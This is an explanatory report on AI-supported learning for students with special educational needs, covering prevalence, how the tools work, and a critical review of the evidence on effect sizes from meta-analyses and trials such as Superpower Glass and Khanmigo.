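# AI-supported learning for students with special educational needs: fairness, accessibility and the state of the evidence

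## Who has special educational needs, and which AI tools do they use?

Students have special educational needs (SEN) if a learning difficulty or disability means they need support beyond ordinary teaching. The term covers both a child with mild dyslexia who needs longer to read a worksheet and a child with profound disabilities who attends a special school. Students across this range now use artificial intelligence (AI) tools that caption speech, read text aloud, rewrite difficult passages, choose practice exercises or hold a tutoring conversation. In an OECD working paper, *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support students with special education needs*, Linsenmayer (2025) found substantial gaps in the research on how these tools help or harm such students.

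### Who counts

In England, the official *Schools Guide to the 0 to 25 SEND Code of Practice* says a child has SEN if a learning difficulty or disability "calls for special educational provision". According to Bury Council's *What is SEN*, such a child either finds learning significantly harder than most children of the same age or has a disability that hinders the use of facilities schools generally provide. The Department for Education's *Special educational needs in England* reports that in January 2026, 6.0% of pupils had an education, health and care (EHC) plan, a legal document that sets out a child's support. Another 14.8% had "SEN support", which schools arrange without such a plan. The two groups together include more than 1.8 million pupils, about one in five.

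In the United States, a student qualifies under the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act (IDEA) only if a team of professionals finds that the student has one of thirteen listed kinds of disability, that it harms academic performance, and that the student needs special education. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), in *Students With Disabilities* (2024), counted 7.5 million such students in 2022–23, or 15% of public school enrolment. The share was 8.3% in 1976–77, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *2025 Annual Report to Congress on the Individuals with Disabilities Education Act* (2025). By 2024 the count had reached 8,194,424, according to The Advocacy Institute's *Number of IDEA-eligible Students Increases 3 Percent in 2024; Tops 8 Million*. K-12 Dive reported that total enrolment fell by 0.3% in a year, so the share is probably now closer to 16%.

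Every eligible US student has an individualized education program (IEP), a legally required plan that school officials, parents and sometimes the student write together. It records the student's present level of achievement, annual goals and the services needed to reach them, as the US Government Accountability Office explains in *Special Education* (2026). It also sets the student's accommodations, which are changes in how a student takes in material or shows knowledge that leave what is taught or tested unchanged. Reading a science paper aloud to a student is an accommodation, but reading aloud a test of reading accuracy is not, because the student no longer has to do what the test measures. Many accommodations rely on assistive technology, meaning a device or program that lets a person do something a disability makes hard.

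Rules and funding affect these percentages, so they do not show that English children have more disabilities than American ones. The share also varies within the United States, from 12% in Idaho and Hawaii to 21% in New York, Pennsylvania and Maine. The European Agency for Special Needs and Inclusive Education applies one working definition to every country, yet its *European Agency Statistics on Inclusive Education* (2025) reports official decisions of SEN for 2.13% of primary pupils in Luxembourg and 20.23% in Lithuania. England's share fell from 21.1% in 2010 to 14.6% in 2018, and FFT Education Datalab's *More pupils have special educational needs than you might think* (2018) attributes part of the fall to reforms in 2014. The share has since risen almost to its 2010 level. In Texas, where the state now pays schools $1,000 for each initial evaluation, the count rose by 10.5% in one year.

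Changes in which students are identified as having special educational needs (SEN) can alter the attainment gap, the difference in average scores between students with and without SEN, even if no student learns more. Suppose schools begin to identify students with milder difficulties, who score above the existing SEN average but below the average for students without SEN. Both averages then rise, and the gap can widen or narrow.

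### The main groups

According to 2024 figures in Disability Scoop's *Special Ed Enrollment Tops 8 Million Nationwide* (2026), a third of US school-age students in special education have specific learning disabilities, which are difficulties with particular academic skills: reading (dyslexia), writing (dysgraphia) or numbers (dyscalculia). Speech or language impairments, such as stuttering or trouble forming sentences, account for about 17%. Autism, which affects social communication and often brings repetitive behaviour or strong reactions to noise and change, accounts for nearly 15%. Intellectual disability, a broad limitation in reasoning and everyday skills, accounts for 5.5%. Federal rules place attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), which makes it hard to sustain attention or hold back impulses, under "other health impairment", a category that also includes epilepsy and asthma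 and accounts for 16% of the total. Hearing, visual and physical impairments each account for 2% or less.

In England, by contrast, autism is the most common main need among pupils with an EHC plan (33.5%), while speech, language and communication needs are the most common among pupils on SEN support (25.7%). Specific learning difficulties account for only about one in ten of all pupils with recorded needs. The Department for Education warns that these labels are not diagnoses, and that an autistic child may be recorded under speech and language.

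Single labels also hide how often needs overlap. Linsenmayer notes that dyscalculia frequently occurs with dyslexia, yet if a student has two disabilities and receives services for only one, NCES counts only that one. A student with dyslexia and ADHD may like having the page read aloud but still lose focus after two minutes, so results from students who have only dyslexia may not apply to students who have both.

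Most of these students learn in ordinary classrooms. More than 68% of those in US special education spend at least 80% of the day there, and 57.8% of English pupils with an EHC plan attend mainstream schools. They therefore use the software their school has bought for everyone, as well as any assistive technology of their own. Universal design for learning is a framework for planning lessons that offer several ways to take in material, take part and show knowledge, so that fewer students need separate adjustments. A teacher who follows it might give the whole class a text with a read-aloud button and let anyone answer by voice.

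### How the tools work

The University of Oxford's *Use of AI in common Disabled Students’ Allowance Assistive Technology (AT) software* (2026) sorts products by how much content the AI creates. "AI-light" software converts existing content, for instance spoken mathematics into written equations. "AI-medium" software restructures the student's own material, as when a captioning app also summarises the lecture. "AI-heavy" software produces new academic content. The scheme is for university students, but it is also useful for schools because newly written text, unlike a conversion, cannot be checked word by word against an original.

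Text-to-speech software reads written text aloud. It first expands symbols and abbreviations, so that "5 cm" becomes "five centimetres", then converts spelling into speech sounds and generates audio with a neural network trained on recorded voices. Many programs highlight each word as the voice reaches it. The software cannot read a scanned worksheet directly, because a scan is an image. A separate program must first recognise the letters, columns and tables, since text read straight across two columns makes no sense.

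Automatic speech recognition turns speech into text. The software cuts sound into slices of a few hundredths of a second, measures the frequencies in each, and uses a neural network trained on transcribed recordings to find the most likely sequence of words. Captions and dictation depend on it, and some reading practice does too. KOBI, an app that came into general classrooms across Slovenia in 2024, uses it to give children with dyslexia feedback while they read aloud. Researchers usually report accuracy as the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a teacher speaks 100 words and the captions get six wrong, miss three and add one, the rate is 10%. The software uses context to guess unclear words, which helps with captions but can hide mistakes in reading practice. If a child reads "horse" for "house", the software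 may transcribe "house" because it is more likely in that sentence.

Automatic text simplification rewrites a passage in shorter sentences and more common words. Older systems used word lists to replace rare words and rules to split long sentences. Newer tools often pass the text to a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of writing to produce plausible continuations, with an instruction such as "rewrite this for a ten-year-old and keep the scientific terms". Because the model writes a new text, it can drop a condition or change "may" to "does". A simplified passage that loses content is no longer an accommodation, because it changes what the student learns.

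Adaptive practice software picks the next exercise from an estimate of what the student knows. Calcularis 2.0, a mathematics program for children with dyscalculia, covers more than 250 linked skills and updates its estimates as the child plays. Suppose a program using one common method estimates a 50% chance that a student has mastered a skill. It assumes that a student who has mastered the skill still slips 10% of the time, and that one who has not will guess correctly 20% of the time. A correct answer raises the estimate to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), about 82%. A wrong answer lowers it to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.40), about 11%, regardless of why the student got it wrong.

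An AI tutor is a program built on a large language model that teaches or gives hints in conversation. Each time the student writes, the program sends the model the developer's standing instructions ("give a hint before the answer"), the conversation so far and sometimes pages from the course. The model builds its reply a word or part of a word at a time, choosing at each step among likely continuations, so the reply can be fluent but wrong. Unlike adaptive practice software, an AI tutor keeps no running estimate of the student's skills unless the developer adds one. Developers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a small set of chosen texts. The Learning Engineering Virtual Institute, a US research programme, fine-tuned a model on federal reviews of education research for a chatbot that advises teachers and parents of struggling readers.

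### One science lesson

Maya, an invented student, is twelve, has dyslexia and is learning why salt dissolves faster in hot water. Her teacher's explanation appears as live captions on the board. A deaf classmate relies on them, but they scroll too fast for Maya, who gets more from the saved transcript when text-to-speech reads it to her afterwards. The worksheet is a scan, so software has to recognise the letters before text-to-speech can read it aloud. She can't follow one paragraph even when she hears it, so a simplification tool shortens it.

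Maya dictates her account of the experiment. The software writes "salute" instead of "solute", an error that a student with dyslexia may not notice. The practice quiz has no read-aloud button. She misreads "solvent" as "solution" and answers wrongly, and the program sends her back to material she has already understood. At home she asks an AI tutor why stirring helps, but her spelling is so irregular that the usefulness of the reply depends on whether the model has interpreted her question correctly.

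### What a tool is for, and what would make it fair

The voice that reads Maya's worksheet gives her access to a science lesson but is not meant to teach her to read. KOBI is meant to teach reading, so a study of it should test whether children read better once the app is off. The chatbot for teachers and parents and the programs that draft IEPs are meant to save adults' time. Studies often conflate these three aims, although each needs its own measure. To measure access, researchers can test what a student understands while using the tool. To measure a skill, they need an unaided test, which the student takes without the AI tool under evaluation but with their usual accommodations. To measure staff time, they have to count hours and also check that what reaches the student has not got worse.

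*Accommodating students with special education needs in PISA* (Guez, Voisin and Piacentini, 2025) reports on a pilot in PISA, the OECD's international test of fifteen-year-olds. Students with SEN found the built-in tools helpful, particularly the read-aloud and contrast features. This is encouraging evidence about access, but it doesn't show whether anyone's reading improved.

"Fair" also has several meanings. It can mean equal access, so that every student can open the tool, operate it and follow its output. Most legal duties apply here. It can mean equal accuracy, so that dictation makes no more errors for a student who stutters than for one who does not. It can also mean a smaller attainment gap. A tool can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. Suppose a program is equally accessible and accurate for all students, and average scores rise from 100 points to 110 for students without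 SEN and from 80 to 86 for students with SEN. Both groups have gained, but the gap has grown from 20 points to 24. The program is fair in the first two senses but not the third, so a claim of fairness is of little use unless it specifies which meaning is intended.

### How researchers measure an effect

Scores tend to rise over a school year whatever software a student uses. To measure a tool's effect, researchers therefore need a comparison group of similar students who don't use it. In a randomised trial, they choose at random which students, classes or schools use the tool. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average in motivation, help at home and everything else, so researchers can attribute a later difference in scores to the tool.

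A study can have a comparison group and still not show what caused a gain. Linsenmayer describes an experiment with more than 60 Spanish-speaking students with dyslexia, all of whom received professional language training. One group also played DytectiveU, a set of adaptive reading games, for eight weeks, and improved more on three literacy tasks. But the games also gave that group extra practice, and the same hours with a teacher or a workbook might have helped as much.

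Sometimes researchers cannot assign support by lottery, because schools cannot withhold support that the law requires. Chalkbeat, a US education news site, reported in 2026 that Marcus Winters of Boston University and five colleagues had studied special education itself, using test scores from Connecticut, Indiana and Massachusetts. Students' scores had been falling relative to their peers before schools identified a disability, and rose afterwards. The researchers estimated that a student at the 30th percentile, who outscores 30% of peers, would climb 7 to 15 percentile points over three years. The range is wide because nobody could observe the same students without services. The researchers reached the higher figure by assuming that the students' decline would have continued, and the lower one by assuming that it would have levelled off.

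To compare results from different tests, researchers use an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (SD). If students with a tool average 103, the comparison group averages 100 and the SD is 15, the effect size is 0.2 SD. That would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. If scores follow a bell curve, the gains that Winters and his colleagues found are roughly 0.2 to 0.4 SD. The choice of SD matters in studies of students with SEN because a group selected for low reading scores might have an SD of 10 instead of 15, and the same three-point difference would then be 0.3 SD.

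## What do studies of AI teaching for disabled students show, and can they be trusted?

Nearly all published studies of AI teaching for disabled students report gains, many of them very large. The newest meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of intervention using artificial intelligence for students with disabilities* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026), pooled the results of 16 studies into one estimate of 1.263 SD, enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 90th. Marcus Winters and his colleagues estimate the effect of special education itself at roughly 0.2 to 0.4 SD after three years. Most of the AI programmes ran for only three to twelve weeks, so an effect at least three times as large would be surprising, and the details of the studies suggest that the true effect is smaller.

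Park and colleagues searched eight databases for studies published in English up to October 2025. Of the 16 studies they included, five concern learning disabilities such as dyslexia, four concern autism, three concern intellectual disability, and one each concerns ADHD, behavioural disorders, psychological disorders and motor disabilities. The programmes have little in common. One gave eight-year-olds arithmetic practice chosen by adaptive software, another gave teenagers a mental-health chatbot and a fitness app, and another taught university students the backstroke with the help of a swimming simulation. Exposure ranged from a single four-minute session to 48 weeks. One paper reports only that pupils received an "AI strategy" and does not describe the system.

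The 95% interval runs from 0.950 to 1.576 SD, but it covers only the uncertainty from having a limited number of students and studies. If most of the studies overstate their effects, the interval is centred on too high a number, however narrow it is. The results also differ far more than chance would produce. The figures that Park and colleagues report imply that about 91% of the variation reflects differences between the studies rather than luck in who took part. Because the average combines results on topics as different as arithmetic, insomnia and backstroke, it is a poor guide to what any one product will do.

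### The What Works Clearinghouse standards

Park and colleagues judged the quality of the studies by the standards of the What Works Clearinghouse, the US Department of Education's service for reviewing education research. A reviewer first checks whether the researchers assigned participants to groups at random and, if they did, then checks attrition, the loss of participants before the final test. Attrition matters because students who leave are rarely typical. If those who find an app frustrating drop out, the remaining users will score better than the original group would have. A randomised trial with low attrition meets the standards "without reservation".

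If a trial lost too many participants, or if the researchers did not randomise, the study can still pass a weaker check called baseline equivalence, which requires the groups remaining at the end to have had similar scores at the start. The Clearinghouse accepts a starting difference of up to 0.25 SD, but researchers must adjust for it statistically if it exceeds 0.05 SD. A study that passes meets the standards "with reservation", while one that fails or has no comparison group does not meet them.

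None of the 16 studies met the standards without reservation; six met them with reservation and ten failed. The only randomised trial was among the six, and presumably missed the top rating because it lost too many participants. Four of the ten failures had no comparison group. In another, 35 autistic children and teenagers used a therapy platform for 48 weeks and only five served as a comparison. One measure was developmental age, the age at which a typical child reaches the same level, which rises in most children over 48 weeks with or without software.

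Park and colleagues compared effects by outcome, disability, school level and who delivered the programme, but not by quality rating. So their paper doesn't show whether the six better studies found smaller effects than the ten that failed.

### Do other reviews agree?

Paglialunga and Melogno (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Based Interventions for Students with Learning Disabilities*, reviewed 11 studies of students with dyslexia and other specific learning disabilities. All 11 reported positive results. The reviewers also rated the risk that flaws in each study's design had skewed its results, known as risk of bias. They rated seven studies as moderate, three as high, one as serious and none as low. Some of these ratings are generous. One study rated "moderate" is a case study, and the reviewers used only its results for one student with dyslexia, who had worked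 on mathematics worksheets written by ChatGPT. The study rated "serious" reports how accurately an algorithm classified its input and how much effort it saved users, but not what anyone learned.

Paglialunga and Melogno call the unanimous success "statistically improbable" and suspect publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish successes but not failures. A rough calculation supports them. The 11 papers describe ten independent experiments. If each experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the chance that all ten would do so is 0.8^10, or about 11%. If each had a 50% chance, which is plausible for a small study of a modest effect, the figure falls to about one in a thousand. Ten successes out of ten would be unsurprising only if the true effects were very large, which is disputed.

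Four of these 11 studies are also among Park's 16, so the two reviews do not confirm each other independently.

A second meta-analysis, *AI-based educational interventions for enhancing cognitive learning processes in students with disabilities* (Han, Deng and colleagues, 2026), pooled 42 effect sizes from 20 studies and found a smaller overall effect of 0.726 SD. The effect was 0.817 SD for attention, 0.783 for memory and 0.691 for managing cognitive load, the mental effort that a task demands. Programmes that used robots tended to show larger gains. The effects are still very large by the standards of education research, but they concern mental processes rather than attainment. A student who can hold more items in memory after training does not necessarily read or calculate better.

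Park and colleagues describe a 2025 meta-analysis by Feng and colleagues, who pooled 38 studies of generative AI (systems that produce new text, images or speech) for autistic children. Feng and colleagues found significant gains in social and emotional skills, which varied with the type of AI and the length of the programme. Some of the studies were randomised, and others were quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers compared groups without assigning children to them at random. It is puzzling that Feng and colleagues found 38 studies, because Park and colleagues looked for AI of any kind and kept only four autism studies, one of which used a generative model. Feng and colleagues must have had much wider criteria for either generative AI or adequate studies. Park and colleagues' own estimate for social outcomes is 0.43 SD, about a third of their overall average.

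Several other reviews did not pool effects. Pittas and Nussbaumer (2025), in *A systematic review of the effects of AI on the educational performance*, summarised 15 studies of children with neurodevelopmental disabilities, such as autism and ADHD. Nantaburom and Wetcho (2026), in *The role of artificial intelligence in special and inclusive education*, sorted 21 studies by theme. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence in Inclusive Education* (2025) covers 16 studies and concludes that AI tools improve personalisation, accessibility and engagement, but lists the reliance on short-term studies as a limitation. Reviews like these show what researchers have tried, but publishing more of them won't make the underlying studies stronger.

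### Why schools should not expect 1.26 SD

Researchers often select students for their low test scores. Part of a low score is bad luck, such as a poor night's sleep or a run of wrong guesses, and bad luck tends not to repeat. The group will therefore score higher next time even without any teaching. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

The size of the rise depends on the test's reliability, which is the share of the variation in scores that reflects lasting differences between students. The lowest-scoring quarter of students average 1.27 SD below the average for all students. If the test has a reliability of 0.8 and they retake it without any teaching, their expected average is about 1.02 SD below (0.8 × 1.27), an apparent gain of 0.25 SD. On a test with an average of 100 and an SD of 15, that is a rise from about 81 to about 85.

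The standard deviation (SD) of pretest scores in the lowest quarter is only about 0.49 times the SD for everyone. Researchers who divide the rise of 0.25 by this smaller SD will report an effect size of about 0.5 SD, double what they would report using the SD for everyone.

If researchers draw a comparison group from the same population, using the same test and cut-off, both groups should show the same 0.25 SD rise. Subtracting one group's gain from the other's removes that rise, along with whatever both groups learned in ordinary lessons. The subtraction does not correct the divisor, however. If a program gives its users a true advantage of 0.2 SD on the scale of all students, researchers who divide by the group's own pretest spread will still report about 0.4.

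A comparison group from a different population can create a false effect. Suppose researchers match students who score 80 in a mainstream class averaging 100 with students who score 80 in a special class averaging 75. If the test has a reliability of 0.8 in both classes, the mainstream students' average will rise to about 84 on a retest, and the special-class students' average will fall to about 79. If only the mainstream students have the app, it will seem to raise scores by five points. A check of baseline equivalence would not reveal the problem, because both groups started with identical scores.

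Even well-matched groups may differ in more than their use of AI. The DytectiveU games, for example, also gave one group extra practice. In nine of Park's 16 studies, researchers delivered the programme, so the students had both the software and the attention of an interested researcher, who will not be there in ordinary schools. Park and colleagues found only one study that mentions training the people who delivered the programme, and only one that reports checking whether they delivered it as planned.

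The choice of test can also produce a large effect. In one of the autism studies, children played a game for four minutes while software scored their expressions of happiness, anger and surprise, and the researchers then measured the quality of those same expressions. A gain on such a test shows that the children learned the exercise, but not that their classmates will understand them better. A short programme can improve a narrow skill far more than a broad one such as reading comprehension, so tests close to the practised task tend to give large effect sizes. Such gains also may not last, and Paglialunga and Melogno found no study that had tracked students over an extended period.

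Small samples and unpublished null results can together inflate the average effect in a meta-analysis. With six students in each group, a difference in final scores must reach about 1.3 standard deviations (SD) to be significant in a standard significance test. With 30 in each group, the threshold is about 0.5 SD. Suppose the true effect is 0.3 SD and many teams test it with six students per group. Most will find nothing significant, but a few will, by chance, find an effect of 1.3 SD or more, over four times the true one. If only those few publish, a meta-analysis will average these inflated results. The smallest study in Park had six participants in total, and the largest had 205.

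Park and colleagues ran two checks for missing studies and concluded that there was no sign of publication bias. One was the fail-safe number, which estimates how many unpublished null results would make the pooled effect non-significant. They report 26,220, against a conventional threshold of 90. But this number bears only on whether the effect is zero, so it cannot be used to tell a true effect of 1.26 SD from one of 0.3 SD. Anything that inflates the published results also inflates the fail-safe number.

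The figure is also implausibly high for 16 studies. Their results would have to lie on average more than 16 standard errors from zero to produce it (a standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate). In a study of 60 students, an effect of 1.26 SD lies only about 4.5 standard errors from zero. The calculation probably treated all 63 effect sizes in the 16 papers as if each came from a separate study.

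They also ran Egger's test, which checks whether smaller studies report larger effects, and found no significant result (p = 0.346). With so few studies, the test often misses real bias, and here there were hardly any large studies to compare with the small ones.

### Claims in Park's paper that its analysis does not support

Park and colleagues conclude in their abstract that AI interventions are effective, and more so as "collaborative support tools, rather than replacing teachers". This overstates their results, which, as they correctly write at the end of the paper, "do not establish a causal effect".

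The advice about teachers may well be right, but no analysis in the paper tests it. That would take a comparison between AI used alongside a teacher and the same AI used without one. The nearest thing is a comparison of studies by who delivered the programme, and the intervals printed for it are wrong. All four exclude the estimates that they are supposed to surround:

| Who delivered the programme | Studies | Estimate (SD) | Interval as printed | Interval implied by the standard error |
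|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 9 | 1.58 | 0.03 to 1.25 | 1.25 to 1.91 |
| Teacher | 3 | 1.60 | 0.05 to 1.17 | 1.17 to 2.03 |
| Caregiver | 2 | 0.41 | 0.02 to 0.10 | 0.12 to 0.70 |
| Not reported | 2 | 0.87 | 0.04 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 1.24 |

The error probably came from miscopying columns. In each row, the first printed number matches the square of the standard error, and the second matches the lower limit of the correct interval, apart from rounding. The estimates may still be correct.

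Even with the intervals corrected, the comparison doesn't show that teachers make AI more effective. Both caregiver studies involved autistic children and measured social or emotional skills, and one of them is the only randomised trial in the pool. Their smaller effects could be due to the children studied, the skills measured or that trial's better design. Park and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot attribute the difference to who delivered the programme.

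The abstract also lists ADHD, cognitive outcomes and university students among the categories with the largest effects. The ADHD and cognitive results come from the same study, in which six boys aged seven to ten used a training program called ReadON.ai for ten weeks, with no comparison group. The university result comes from the backstroke study of 22 participants. Park and colleagues give its effect as 3.27 SD, which contradicts the same row of their table, where the three underlying effects average 0.93 with no spread.

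To compare categories, Park and colleagues treated the 63 effect sizes as independent. Twelve of them come from those same six boys, so the differences between categories look more certain than they are.

### Arithmetic practice in Sweden

Joakim Samuelsson's 2023 study is much larger than most in this field. Paglialunga and Melogno report that it covered 1,006 Swedish eight-year-olds, who spent ten minutes of each mathematics lesson on arithmetic facts for six weeks. In one group, an AI engine chose the number combinations each child needed to practise. The other groups memorised number facts, had guided learning or continued with standard teaching. Across all the children, the AI practice had the largest effect, at 0.80 SD.

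Among the 246 children who scored in the lowest quarter on the pretest, however, memorisation had a larger effect (1.94 SD) than AI practice (1.63 SD). Paglialunga and Melogno quote the 1.63 in their abstract as one of the strongest results for AI, but give the 1.94 only in a table. The comparison matters to a teacher deciding how to help the weakest children in the class, because a method without AI did at least as well.

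*Memorization versus conceptual practice with number combinations*, a related Swedish study by Östergren, Träff, Samuelsson and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion. It sorted second-graders into six groups by their number skills. Memorisation produced more improvement than conceptual practice in every group except the high achievers, and three of the groups that benefited had mathematical learning difficulties. Neither method used AI, but the finding suggests that an AI arithmetic program should be judged by whether it works better than simple drill.

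The figure of 1.63 SD is hard to take at face value in any case. Paglialunga and Melogno do not say whether it compares the children with the standard-teaching group or with their own pretest. A gain over pretest would include regression to the mean and six weeks of ordinary learning. The study did not assign children to the AI at random, and Park and colleagues rate it as failing the Clearinghouse standards. They also list its participants as having mathematics learning disabilities, although Samuelsson identified them by pretest scores, not diagnosis. Park and colleagues' own criteria require formally identified disabilities, so the study should not have been in the pool.

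### ChatGPT for reading and for English conversation

Gharaibeh and Basulayyim studied 60 children with dyslexia in the United Arab Emirates, aged about eight to eleven. Thirty had interactive reading sessions in Arabic with ChatGPT, which included comprehension exercises, speech-sound practice, immediate feedback and rewards. The other 30 had standard instruction. The ChatGPT group scored 1.66 standard deviations higher on reading comprehension, a difference that would take a child from the 50th percentile to about the 95th.

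This is one of the better studies in the pool, because it had a comparison group of equal size and met the Clearinghouse standards with reservations. But the ChatGPT group had sessions with a researcher on top of the standard instruction that both groups received. The 1.66 SD therefore combines the effects of ChatGPT, extra reading practice, an additional adult and rewards, which cannot be separated. Park and colleagues could not find the length, number or frequency of the sessions in the paper, so a school could not repeat the programme or work out how much time it would take. The result is a good reason to run a trial in which the comparison group spends the same hours reading with a person or a workbook.

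There is much less evidence on students with intellectual disabilities. In *Generative conversational AI*, Elkot, Youssif and colleagues (2025) tested ChatGPT as a partner for English conversation. According to Park and colleagues, the study included 12 students aged ten to thirteen with mild intellectual disabilities, six in each group, and a teacher ran 15- to 20-minute sessions twice a week for 12 weeks. In a group of six, one student whose score rises by 3 standard deviations (SD) raises the average by 0.5 SD, so a single unusual child can produce what looks like a respectable effect.

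Elkot and colleagues found that guided conversations with ChatGPT gave better results than free ones. For teachers who already intend to use a chatbot, this suggests planning the conversation rather than just handing over the device. The finding does not show that talking to ChatGPT teaches more English than talking to a classmate or a teaching assistant.

Randomised trials are possible even with small numbers of students with intellectual disabilities. *App-based mathematical intervention for youth with intellectual disabilities* (2023) randomly assigned 30 students aged 10 to 16 in a test of an arithmetic app that lasted up to 12 weeks. The app group improved significantly more in arithmetic fact fluency than the control group. The app used explicit instruction, in which the teacher or program demonstrates each step before the student practises it, and the researchers do not present it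 as AI. The evidence for it is better than for any of the three AI programmes for students with intellectual disabilities in Park's pool.

### Glasses that name emotions

The only randomised trial among the 16 studies tested Superpower Glass, software that runs on Google's smart glasses. It recognises the facial expression of the person in front of the child and gives a visual or spoken cue for one of eight emotions. Catalin Voss of Stanford University and colleagues randomly assigned 71 autistic children aged 6 to 12 to two groups. According to Medical Xpress's *Digital intervention ups socialization in children with autism* (2019), 40 children used the glasses alongside applied behaviour analysis, a common therapy that rewards wanted behaviour, and 31 had the therapy alone. Families ran 20-minute sessions at home four times a week for six weeks.

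HCPLive's *Study Explores Efficacy of Wearable Tech for Children with ASD* reports that the children with glasses gained 4.58 points more than the others on the socialisation part of the Vineland Adaptive Behavior Scales, a measure of everyday skills (p = 0.005). The scale has an SD of 15 in the general population, so the difference is about 0.3 SD. This is a quarter of Park's average and close to what a useful educational programme can plausibly achieve. The children with glasses also improved more on other measures, including the Social Responsiveness Scale, but these differences were not statistically significant (Psychiatric News, 2019).

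An earlier pilot of the same glasses shows how much a comparison group matters. In *Exploratory study examining the at-home feasibility of a wearable tool*, 14 families used them for between 4 and 19 weeks, and the children's scores on the Social Responsiveness Scale improved significantly. Twelve families also said that their child made more eye contact. The researchers urged caution because they had no control group, and this caution was justified, as the randomised trial did not find a significant advantage on that scale. The glasses may still have a small effect on those scores that a trial of 71 children could not detect, but the pilot's result can't be used to estimate its size.

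The trial has its own weaknesses. The Vineland and the Social Responsiveness Scale both depend largely on parents' reports, and these parents knew whether their child had the glasses. Families who had spent six weeks running sessions may have been readier to notice progress. When a company prepared to sell the product, *Tech firm's 'Superpower Glass' for autism not so super, experts say* (Furfaro, 2019) reported that researchers were unimpressed with the study behind it. The trial still provides the most informative result in Park's pool because it assigned the glasses to children at random.

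A newer randomised trial, published by Koegel and colleagues in 2025, tested whether AI could help autistic adolescents and adults make more empathetic statements. Park and colleagues cite it when discussing how many autistic participants drop out of studies, but it is not among their 16 studies, although their criteria admitted participants of all ages. The outcome again sounds close to the skill that participants practised, so the trial is better evidence about that skill than about friendships or schoolwork. Park and colleagues include no ADHD study stronger than the one of six boys.

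### Which students are missing?

None of Park's 16 studies has a group of deaf or hard-of-hearing students, or of blind or partially sighted students. None focuses on students whose main difficulty is with speech or language, although they are one of the largest groups in the United States and England. The three studies of intellectual disability include only students with mild disabilities. The average of 1.263 SD therefore doesn't show how well AI teaching works for a child who has a severe intellectual disability, stutters or uses sign language.

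Park and colleagues may have missed relevant research because they excluded single-case designs, in which researchers measure one student many times with and without a programme. Researchers often use these designs for rare disabilities because they can't recruit enough students for two groups. By their own account, Park and colleagues excluded a larger body of research than they considered. They cite a survey of 12,669 articles in 33 special education journals, in which 14.2% used single-case designs and 11.3% were group experiments.

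Their table also gives each study a single type of disability and has no separate result for students with more than one, such as both dyslexia and ADHD.

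## What do large trials of AI tutors say about these students?

Researchers have tested AI tutors on thousands of students in ordinary schools, and the gains are far smaller than the 1.263 SD that Park and colleagues calculated for disabled students. Three of these studies give separate results for students with disabilities. Two are randomised trials in the same Tennessee school district, and neither was precise enough to show whether the tutor helped these students more or less than their classmates. In the third, which was not randomised, researchers concluded that an AI reading tutor had cut the attainment gap for students with disabilities by two-thirds, but their own figures suggest a cut of about a fifth, which could easily be due to chance.

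### Stanford's count of the evidence

In November 2026, Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford University updated the university's review of generative AI in education. They count 52 papers with strong causal evidence from randomised trials or studies with carefully chosen comparison groups, up from 20 in the March edition. Most of the new research took place in universities, but five of the new studies tested tools for students in US schools. The March edition had no such studies.

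Any gains in the larger school trials were modest. In Taiwan, 770 high-school students learned Python for five months with the same AI tutor. Those whose exercises were ordered to suit their progress scored 0.15 SD higher on an unaided test than those who followed a fixed order. In a trial with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone, those who used Google's Gemini in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks scored 0.258 SD higher than those who had standard lessons. The gains were larger for students who had started ahead.

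Walker and colleagues write that the new papers offer little evidence on whether AI reduces or reinforces inequality. Their appendix summarises each of the 52 papers in a few lines, and none of the summaries includes a result for students with disabilities, although at least two of the papers, on the tutors NUMI and Coursemojo, do report such results. The review stops at June 2026, so it does not include a trial of the tutor Khanmigo published in August, which has the most useful result for these students.

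One of the best-known trials in the review shows why researchers need to test students without AI as well as measure their scores with it. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students in Türkiye four 90-minute sessions of mathematics practice. Some used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and some had no AI. The ordinary chatbot improved students' practice scores, but those students then scored 17% worse than the group without AI on an exam where nobody could use it. The version with hints largely avoided this harm.

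Another trial tested LearnLM, a Google model trained for teaching, on the mathematics platform Eedi. For seven weeks, 165 students aged 13 to 15 in five UK schools chatted with a tutor when they got stuck. In some randomly chosen sessions, a person wrote the messages. In the others, LearnLM drafted them and an expert tutor checked each one before sending it. Students did at least as well with the AI drafts, and better on new topics. But an expert could catch the model's misreading of a badly spelled question, so the result may not hold for a student like Maya, who uses a chatbot alone at home.

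The Stanford summaries do not report results separately for students with SEN in either trial. If about one in five of the Eedi students had SEN, as in England as a whole, the trial included only about 34 such students, too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

### Khanmigo in remedial mathematics

Khanmigo is the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a non-profit organisation that offers online lessons and exercises. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) tested it for two school years in 18 middle schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee. The roughly 2,500 participants were in daily remedial mathematics sessions of 25 to 40 minutes, usually because they had scored low on a screening test.

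The researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades in each school. Students in those grades spent the sessions on Khan Academy exercises matched to their test scores and could open a chat with Khanmigo, which gave hints and questions but not answers. The other grades continued their usual remedial work, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other practice software. No group used Khan Academy without Khanmigo, so the trial compares the combination of the two with schools' usual remedial work.

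The researchers measured progress with MAP, a mathematics test that the district gives three times a year. Students in the Khanmigo grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year than the others, and about 0.08 SD more in the second year, when they practised more. A gain of 0.08 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to the 53rd. Field experiments with mathematics software before large language models generally found gains of 0.05 to 0.20 SD, so these gains are near the bottom of that range.

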